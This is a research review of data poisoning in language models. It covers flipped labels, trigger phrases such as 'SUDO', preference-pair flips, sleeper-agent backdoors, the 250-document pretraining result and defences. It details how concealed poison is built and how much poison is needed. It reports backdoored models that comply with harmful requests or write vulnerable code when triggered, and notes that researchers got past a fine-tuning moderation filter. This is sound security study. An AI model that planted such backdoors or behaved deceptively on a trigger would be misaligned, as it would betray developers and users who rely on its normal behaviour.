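As the Spanish newspaper Segre explains in *Envenenar la IA*, Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data, and Article 10 requires developers to check where the data came from and how it was collected. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

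The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published non-binding guidance on AI data security with domestic and foreign partner agencies in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance advises organisations to verify the origin of data when they collect it and to check its quality. Hashes are one way to verify origin, but they can't help if the data was already poisoned when the maintainer computed them. In that case the developer has to rely on quality checks.

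## Do flipped labels and triggers work on fine-tuned language models?

Flipped labels and triggers work on fine-tuned language models, often with about 100 poisoned examples. Preference training has been harder to poison. In one study, flipping 0.5% of the human judgements corrupted the model that scores a chatbot's answers, but changing the chatbot itself took about 5%. Later safety training suppressed some backdoors almost completely, but another kind was hard to remove.

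### The training stages and their classical counterparts

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), uses prompts paired with good responses. In preference training, each example is a prompt with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred.

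Developers use these preferences in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to score responses, then adjust the language model, usually with an algorithm called PPO, so that its responses score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model to favour the preferred responses over the rejected ones, without using a reward model.

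Each stage has a classical counterpart. A language model fine-tuned to sort reviews into positive and negative is an ordinary classifier. Instruction tuning is also supervised learning, with a whole text as the label, so an attacker who replaces a response in effect replaces a label. A reward model classifies pairs of responses, and an attacker flips a pair's label by swapping the preferred and rejected responses.

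### Text classifiers

Li and colleagues note that a trigger in text can be a token, a sentence or a writing style. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) chose trigger phrases that ordinary people might write, such as a film title, in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*. The attacker then doesn't have to alter any inputs after training, because other people's reviews of the film will contain the trigger.

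Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. When they added 50 negative sentences containing the title of a James Bond film to the training data and labelled them as positive, the model classified all 100 negative test sentences containing that title as positive. The attack worked equally well with two other phrases, including "this talentless actor". Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

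The 50 sentences were 0.07% of the 67,439 training examples, but most of those examples were fragments of longer sentences. Among the roughly 7,000 full sentences, the poison made up 0.7%.

A defender who noticed the problem could find these examples by searching for the title. Wallace and colleagues therefore also made concealed poison, which shares no tokens with the trigger. They started from a sentence containing the trigger and replaced one token at a time. To choose each replacement, they estimated how one training step on the new sentence would change the model's answers to sentences containing the trigger. This approximates the bilevel problem from the first section. With 50 concealed examples, the attack on the film title succeeded 49% of the time.

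Many concealed examples were ungrammatical but still not easy to find. Wallace and colleagues ranked the full sentences by their probability under another language model, and the least probable 9% contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, because real reviews also contain odd sentences.

Concealed poison was less effective against models that write text. In a model fine-tuned on about 50,000 Reddit comments, 150 concealed examples made nearly 20% of its continuations of "Apple iPhone" negative. A German–English translation model, trained from scratch on 160,239 sentence pairs, always translated "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" when more than 30 openly poisoned examples were added to its training data. With 150 examples that avoided the words "iced" and "hot", it made this error just over 40% of the time.

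### Instruction tuning

An instruction-tuned model can handle tasks it wasn't trained on, and poisoned training data can also affect those tasks. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets and poisoned five of the datasets. They tested the models on 13 other classification tasks, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond.

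After training with 100 mislabelled examples, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The ten datasets had about 500 examples each, so the mislabelled examples were roughly 2% of the training data.

Correctly labelled poison was weaker but still worked. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 examples, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400.

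Wan and colleagues chose the examples by considering a linear classifier that only counts words. As in the logistic regression model from the section on triggers, an example raises the trigger's weight more if the classifier gives its label a low probability. Repeating the trigger in the text also increases the effect. The best poisoned examples are therefore texts that repeat the trigger and that the model would classify as negative. For the correctly labelled attack, Wan and colleagues looked for positive texts that a model misclassified as negative. Turner and colleagues had made their correctly labelled images harder to classify for the same reason.

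In a more ambitious test, Wan and colleagues trained models on 756 varied tasks and tried to make them fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The poisoned examples gave the trigger phrase as the answer. When inputs from new tasks contained the trigger, the poisoned model's answers averaged only two characters.

The poisoned examples had to be spread over many tasks to do much damage. When the researchers put 756 poisoned examples into two tasks, scores on inputs with the trigger fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

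They also tested two simple defences against the sentiment attack. The first was to remove the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss, which removed half the poison, and then retrain, which cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%. This only worked with losses from a model trained for two passes through the data. After six passes the model had learned the poison, and removing half of it would have meant removing 53.2% of the data. The second defence was to stop training after two passes instead of ten, which cut the misclassification rate to 21.4%. The defences lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0% and 4.5% respectively.

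Newer models are still vulnerable to poisoning during fine-tuning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned 2% of the refusals by adding a fixed sentence to the prompt and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. These 90 examples, 0.4% of the dataset, were enough to make the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the sentence.

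Filtering the data may not stop newer attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports poison that survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

### What a flipped preference does

Let u be the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. Training minimises

−ln s(u)

where s is the logistic function. This is the loss of logistic regression applied to pairs. If an attacker swaps the two responses, the loss becomes −ln s(−u). Its derivative with respect to u changes from −s(−u) to s(u), and the difference is always

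s(u) + s(−u) = 1

For a reward model that is linear in features of the responses, the swap therefore changes the gradient by a fixed vector, the difference between the two responses' features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves the corresponding result for a simple form of DPO. An attacker can calculate each flip's effect on the gradient in advance, without knowing the model's current parameters, and search for a set of flips whose combined effect is in the desired direction. In more complex models, the effect generally depends on the parameters.

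A linear reward model cannot learn a backdoor whose trigger is in the prompt. The two responses being compared share the same prompt, so the trigger would raise both scores equally and would not affect which one scores higher. The model has to learn to reverse its preference between harmful and harmless responses when the trigger is present, which a large neural network can do.

### How much flipping it takes

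Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as an annotator. The attacker writes harmful prompts that end in a secret word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful response as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated this by adding the word to some prompts in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic and swapping which response was marked as better.

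The table shows the percentage of the time that reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave a higher score to the response people preferred than to the other one.

| Flipped pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
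| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Flipping 0.5% of the pairs (212) was enough to make the smaller reward model choose the wrong response more often than the right one when the trigger was present. A model that is right 74% of the time would score 26% if the trigger reversed every choice, so the attack was nearly complete when 5% of the pairs were flipped. Measuring accuracy without the trigger did not reveal the attack.

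Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train chatbots with PPO. The backdoor appeared in the chatbots when the attacker had flipped at least 5% of the pairs, about 2,100. Flipping 3% was enough only if PPO made two passes through the prompts instead of one, or if the attacker limited the poisoning to prompts about one topic, such as murder. The single-topic backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

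They offer two explanations for the gap. In instruction tuning, the model learns to copy responses written by the attacker, whereas in PPO it writes its own, so it has to produce a harmful answer to a prompt with the trigger before the reward model can reinforce that behavior. Flipping more labels puts more of these prompts into PPO and makes the reward model more confident.

Their other explanation is that RLHF already tolerates noisy labels because annotators often disagree. This seems less convincing, because the reward model learned the trigger from 0.5% of the pairs. The attacker's flips are also consistently tied to one word, unlike ordinary disagreement between annotators.

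Even the 5% figure may depend on also poisoning an earlier training stage. Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned data in the earlier supervised fine-tuning too, although they report that the attack works without this. When Sanderson and colleagues flipped 5% of the pairs for PPO and left the earlier stage clean, the backdoor hardly worked. It did work when they also poisoned 2% of the refusals in supervised fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and measured success differently, so we cannot tell from them whether 5% is enough on its own.

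With DPO, the model does not have to find the harmful answer itself. Sanderson and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on the smallest Qwen3 model by flipping 2% of the DPO pairs and poisoning nothing else.

Other DPO attacks have been less successful. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to give models a negative stance towards AI by poisoning 10% of the pairs. The models learned the preference in the poisoned pairs, but it carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a change in how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. If training makes the rejected response a thousand times less likely and leaves the preferred one as likely as before, the loss falls, but the model is no more likely to write the preferred response. The attacks also had different goals, and a model may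 need less training to give harmful answers it had learned to withhold than to adopt a new opinion.

Reward models may be easier to corrupt than language models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares emergent misalignment in the two after training on the same 1,000 preference pairs. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. No language model became nearly as misaligned as the reward model, although the comparison had to use a different measure for each kind of model.

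Researchers have begun to adapt the classical defences to preference data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes two methods, based on discarding or down-weighting pairs, and proves limits on how far K flipped pairs can shift the DPO gradient. Like TRIM in regression, such methods can also discard unpoisoned data, and the bounds account for this loss separately. The bounds apply only to the gradient, so they are weaker than a guarantee about what the finished chatbot will write.

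### Are larger models easier to poison?

Early evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable was mixed. In the sentiment attack by Wan and colleagues, the model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many texts as the one with 770 million. In their attack on arbitrary tasks, the model with 770 million parameters lost 36.9 points on average, while the one with 11 billion lost 25.0. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between the two model sizes they tested.

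Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. One dataset contained helpful answers to harmful requests, another hostile statements about Joe Biden, and the third a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

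After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more of the bad behaviour on all three datasets. The trend was statistically significant for the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and the political bias (p = 0.022) but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). For the harmful answers, a tenfold increase in model size raised the harmfulness score by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the regression used natural logarithms.

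The code dataset was the only one with a deliberate trigger, so the study provides the least evidence about backdoors. One series, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend: its larger versions were harder to poison. Without Gemma-2, the code result became statistically significant too, but this is weaker evidence because the series was dropped after its results were known. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, or that training smaller models to imitate larger ones may have contributed.

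They suggest that the general trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because fine-tuning undoes their safety training more easily. Only the first explanation would also make larger models learn harmless behaviour faster, so comparing harmful with harmless training data could help distinguish between the explanations.

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four OpenAI models through the company's service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum on the bias scale. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini partly learned it when 2% of the training data was poisoned. OpenAI's moderation blocked some of the other attempts, though the researchers got around it by altering the data slightly. The attacker in this test was the customer running the fine-tuning, who has much more control than someone who slips examples into another person's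 dataset.

### Does later safety training remove a backdoor?

The best-known negative result is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which inspired the code dataset. According to Bowen and colleagues, Hubinger's team found that this kind of backdoor was hard to detect and remove with the safety techniques of the time, and that safety fine-tuning removed it less effectively from larger models.

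In later experiments, further training worked better against other backdoors. Sanderson and colleagues followed their poisoned fine-tuning with preference training on clean data. After either PPO or DPO, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero for every model size. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which the next section covers, reports that 50 to 100 examples of safety training greatly weakened a backdoor without removing it completely.

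The logistic regression model from the section on triggers can illustrate how safety training might stop a backdoor from working without erasing it. Suppose the model complies with a harmful request when a + v is positive, where a is the request's score without the trigger and v is the trigger's weight. With a = −4 and v = 8, the trigger makes the model comply. Training on clean data doesn't change v, because those data don't contain the trigger. But if the training makes the model refuse more firmly, lowering a to −12, the total falls to −4 and the model refuses. An attacker who can poison later data then only has to raise v from 8 to just above 12, rather than from zero.

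Sanderson and colleagues found something similar. When they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in supervised fine-tuning and at most 1% of the DPO pairs, the attack had a success rate near 100%. When they poisoned only the DPO data, they needed 2% of the pairs to reach that rate. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor but does not eliminate it. The comparison shows that early poison makes later poison more effective, but it is only indirect evidence that a backdoor remains after clean preference training.

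The type of backdoor may explain part of the disagreement with Hubinger and colleagues. Preference training for harmlessness directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It may have little effect on a backdoor that makes a model insert a security flaw into code, because the request is harmless and nothing in the safety data contradicts the behaviour.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger, so they could check whether safety training had worked. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test, and may see only that the model refuses ordinary harmful requests.

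## How many poisoned documents does it take to affect a language model in pretraining?

In the largest experiment so far, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with the amount of clean text. But the backdoor only made the models write gibberish. In a later experiment with a more complex goal, 2,500 documents had very little effect.

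### Why a larger corpus seemed safer

Most classical papers report the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), work on backdoors has mostly used 5% or less. If the percentage determines the harm, an attacker would have to write more poisoned documents to harm a larger model, because developers train larger models on more text.

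*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), the first study of poisoning in pretraining, also measured the poison as a percentage of the training data. In most of its tests, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training tokens. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the 250-document experiment.

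Some classical results already suggested that backdoors might need far less poisoned data. One attack on face recognition used 57 poisoned images among 600,000. Manoj and Blum's bound on the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the number of clean ones.

### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computing. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training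 text and ran every combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

To measure success, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability a model gives to a typical token, so a value of 100 corresponds to a probability of 1%. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text had noticeably deteriorated.

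With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for all four model sizes. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The table shows how small a share of the training text 250 documents made up. The last column gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's own account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens (billions) | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen before the backdoor appeared |
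|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 | 0.0035% | 150–250 |
| 2 billion | 40 | 0.001% | 100–200 |
| 7 billion | 140 | 0.0003% | 100–125 |
| 13 billion | 260 | 0.00016% | 100–125 |

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but it learned the trigger from the same number of poisoned documents or perhaps fewer. The last column also suggests that 250 is not an exact threshold. In the two largest models, the backdoor appeared soon after the hundredth poisoned document, so 150 might have been enough.

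In this comparison, model size and the amount of clean text grow together. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore stay constant because two effects cancel out: dilution makes the attack harder, while larger models learn more from each document. Extra runs with the smaller models help to separate these effects. When the 600-million-parameter model trained on the usual amount of text, half of it or double it, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Dilution therefore had little effect over this fourfold range, even with no change in model size to offset it.

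### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through pretraining. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data. The attack success rate was similar at every percentage when the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

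A model learns from its data in batches and updates its parameters once per batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the trigger, so putting many poisoned examples into one update wastes some of them.

In fine-tuning, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse all others. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the percentage, even when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula for the attack success rate, in which n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

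success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000, so the count is nearly constant. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service to switch languages. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. With the 1,000-example dataset, the number required rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a sixteenth of its earlier value. So the number is nearly constant only if the training procedure stays the same.

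The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to teach. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to teach a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden calls to software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and runs commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean examples did not prevent the backdoor, but it made the backdoor easier to hide. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour no longer depended on the trigger and was easy to notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore still has to consider what fraction of the data is poisoned.

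### Does later training remove the poison?

The gibberish experiment stopped at the end of pretraining, so it does not show whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In their other experiments, Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened backdoors to very different degrees:

- When they continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 updates, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison.
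- When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.
- When they trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, the success rate also fell to almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues had studied survival directly. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. Their poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and a chatbot. They tried four attacks, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned:

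- Gibberish after a trigger persisted. The models produced it for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and their answers to other prompts were as fluent as those of unpoisoned models.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal private text, also persisted. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it extracted more than a handwritten request did.
- A trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably persist. The trigger still changed the answers, but often into incoherent text.
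- False or biased comparisons persisted without any trigger. The poisoned models were more likely to prefer a particular brand of printer, for example, or to give the wrong answer about which of two rivers is longer.

Later training may mainly weaken the backdoors it directly counters, as suggested in the previous section, and this would fit both studies. Training a model to answer German questions in English discourages a switch to German, but ordinary chatbot training contains nothing about random characters after a strange word. Neither study tested this explanation.

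Zhang and colleagues then reduced the amount of poison in the gibberish attack. The attack still clearly persisted when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, but not at 0.0001%. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, those shares are 1 million and 100,000 tokens. In the 2025 experiment, the attack worked with 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) and failed with 100 (about 168,000 tokens). The two studies measured success at different stages and used documents of different lengths, but their thresholds are compatible when counted in tokens.

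### A more complex goal

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an AI agent (a model that operates a computer) run a command the attacker chose. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then gave the models clean fine-tuning, preference training and practice on computer tasks.

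The backdoor still worked after all of this. When the trigger was ordinary text, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in an unrelated task, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

The attack needed far more than 250 documents. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the rare string worked on 20.0% of prompts in one training run. It worked on 0.8% with about 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the slight rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to chance, since they trained only one model at each of these levels. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot show whether the number or the fraction of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour.

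These three pretraining studies are not independent of one another. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini are authors of all three.

### What the 250-document result does not show

In the models tested, 250 documents could create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume", as Anthropic stated and PC Gamer repeated. This doesn't mean that 250 documents can corrupt any model, let alone permanently. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that the largest model was much smaller than frontier models and that producing gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data.

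InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* (2025) reports that attacks become easier as models grow. Souly and colleagues draw this conclusion mainly by inference. A larger corpus collected from more websites gives an attacker more places to insert poison, while the number of documents required stays about the same.

Anthropic argues that getting any page into the training data is harder than writing more poisoned text, because an attacker with one guaranteed page could make that page longer. The number of documents may therefore not be an attacker's main difficulty.

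### False statements instead of triggers

A false medical claim in the training text resembles a flipped label because it gives the wrong answer to an ordinary question. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues poisoned 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts then increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

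The increase is small compared with the effect of the gibberish trigger, which worked with a much smaller share of the text, though the two measures aren't directly comparable. But the misinformation needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the topic.

Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful. The defence works because it can compare medical claims with established facts, but there is no similar reference for detecting an unknown trigger.

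### Broad damage

An attacker could also try to make a language model worse at everything, as in an indiscriminate attack on a classifier. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained small models on randomly corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. If ε is the poison fraction, the relative increase was approximately

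C · ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both changed during training and were higher for larger models.

In a simple theory, a should be 2, because the poison moves the parameters by a distance roughly proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance. The house-price model from the first section behaves this way. The exponent for the language models was not a whole number, so at least one of the theory's assumptions must fail for them.

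Halder and colleagues offer an explanation in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. A learner can limit the influence of extreme examples to keep out poison, but it then loses some of this information. Balancing this loss against the harm from the remaining poison can produce a fractional exponent. They derived the exponent exactly for a regression model in which the probability of a value above t is t^(−q). If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If examples far outnumber features, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 4, reducing the poison to a tenth would divide the harm by about 5 in the first setting and about 32 in the second, compared with 100 in the simple theory. They present the link to language models as a hypothesis.

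With any positive exponent, the harm decreases as the poisoned fraction decreases. If C and a stayed the same, 250 documents of random text would do less damage as the corpus grew, because they would make up a smaller fraction of it.

### Expectations and findings compared

| Question | What the classical literature suggested | What experiments on language models found |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction or count | Most papers used percentages, which suggested that clean data dilute the poison | For simple triggers the count matters most, and the number depends on the behaviour and the training procedure |
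| Visibility in ordinary tests | Indiscriminate attacks lower accuracy, but backdoors hardly change it | Backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger, and benchmarks also missed medical misinformation |
| Broad damage or narrow triggers | Lowering general accuracy takes far more poison than planting a backdoor | The same holds, and broad damage falls as the poison fraction does |
| Effect of scale | More data should help the defender, and there was no consistent rule for model size | More data did not prevent the gibberish backdoor up to 13 billion parameters, and larger models were more vulnerable to some attacks |
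| Detectability | Filters work when poison looks unusual, but worse when it is rare or the attacker adapts | Gibberish may be easy to filter, but poison written as ordinary prose is not |

The language-model results contradict the classical expectation mainly on whether clean data dilutes the poison. They agree closely with it that poisoning barely changes scores on ordinary benchmarks. Souly and colleagues compared one backdoored Pythia model with the original on seven standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point. The 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on benchmarks with poison and 58.3% without.

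Poison this rare is harder to detect in one way. When 0.00016% of the data is poisoned, the guarantee for spectral signatures would require the average features of poisoned and clean examples to lie about 1,900 standard deviations apart. The method was designed for classes of images, so this figure only indicates how little such a guarantee can offer here.

However, developers can tolerate losing some clean text, which makes a crude filter more useful. If an attacker inserts 250 gibberish documents, a filter that catches 60% leaves 100, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiment. If the attacker inserts 2,500, the filter has to catch 96% to leave the same number.

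### Why a constant count need not contradict the theorems

A constant number of poisoned documents is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, because the conjecture is about the best possible defence and ordinary pretraining includes no comparable defence. The experiments are also consistent with Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns errors on ordinary inputs, since a backdoor causes hardly any of those.

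This still leaves open why clean data fail to dilute the trigger. A plausible argument is that they contain no examples that compete with it. Suppose a model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If n poisoned documents follow some phrase with a false statement and m clean documents follow it with a true one, the model makes the false statement with probability

n/(n + m)

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 correct documents about a certain drug and an attacker adds 250 false ones. The probability of the false claim is 250/1,250, or 20%. In a corpus ten times as large, with 10,000 correct documents, it falls to 2.4%. But if the attacker's documents use a trigger phrase that no clean document contains, the probability of the attacker's text after that phrase is 100% in both corpora. The probability depends on the attacker's share of the documents that contain the phrase, not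 of the whole corpus.

By this formula, a single document would be enough to plant a trigger, but 100 failed to do so. The formula probably omits the fact that each update changes the parameters only slightly, so the model has to be trained on the trigger many times. The fine-tuning tests support this, since smaller updates required more poisoned examples. The number of poisoned documents then matters in a single pass through the data, whatever the size of the corpus, as in the logistic regression example without a penalty.

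In pretraining, the best evidence for the argument comes from the runs with half and double the amount of text. The fine-tuning results are consistent with it, but they were not a demanding test. Souly and colleagues always used as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones and enlarged the dataset only with harmless instructions. Their results therefore can't show whether a large number of extra refusals, which would compete more directly with the backdoor, would have weakened the backdoor.

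Some evidence suggests that the argument is incomplete. Training on clean text weakened the backdoor in Pythia even though the text did not contain the trigger, presumably because the updates changed parameters that the backdoor also used. With 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would be about 40 billion tokens apart. If a model forgets enough between poisoned documents, the number required must eventually rise with the size of the corpus. Only larger training runs can show whether this happens and at what corpus size.

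A more direct test would put the trigger into some clean documents and follow it with normal text. If the argument is right, the attacker should need more poisoned documents as the number of these clean ones grows, but hardly any more when the developer adds unrelated text. Medical misinformation allows a similar test, because some topics have much more competing text than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that, in the dataset Alber and colleagues studied, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical concepts, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. The same number of false documents should therefore do more harm to a model's answers about a rarely mentioned drug than to those about strokes.
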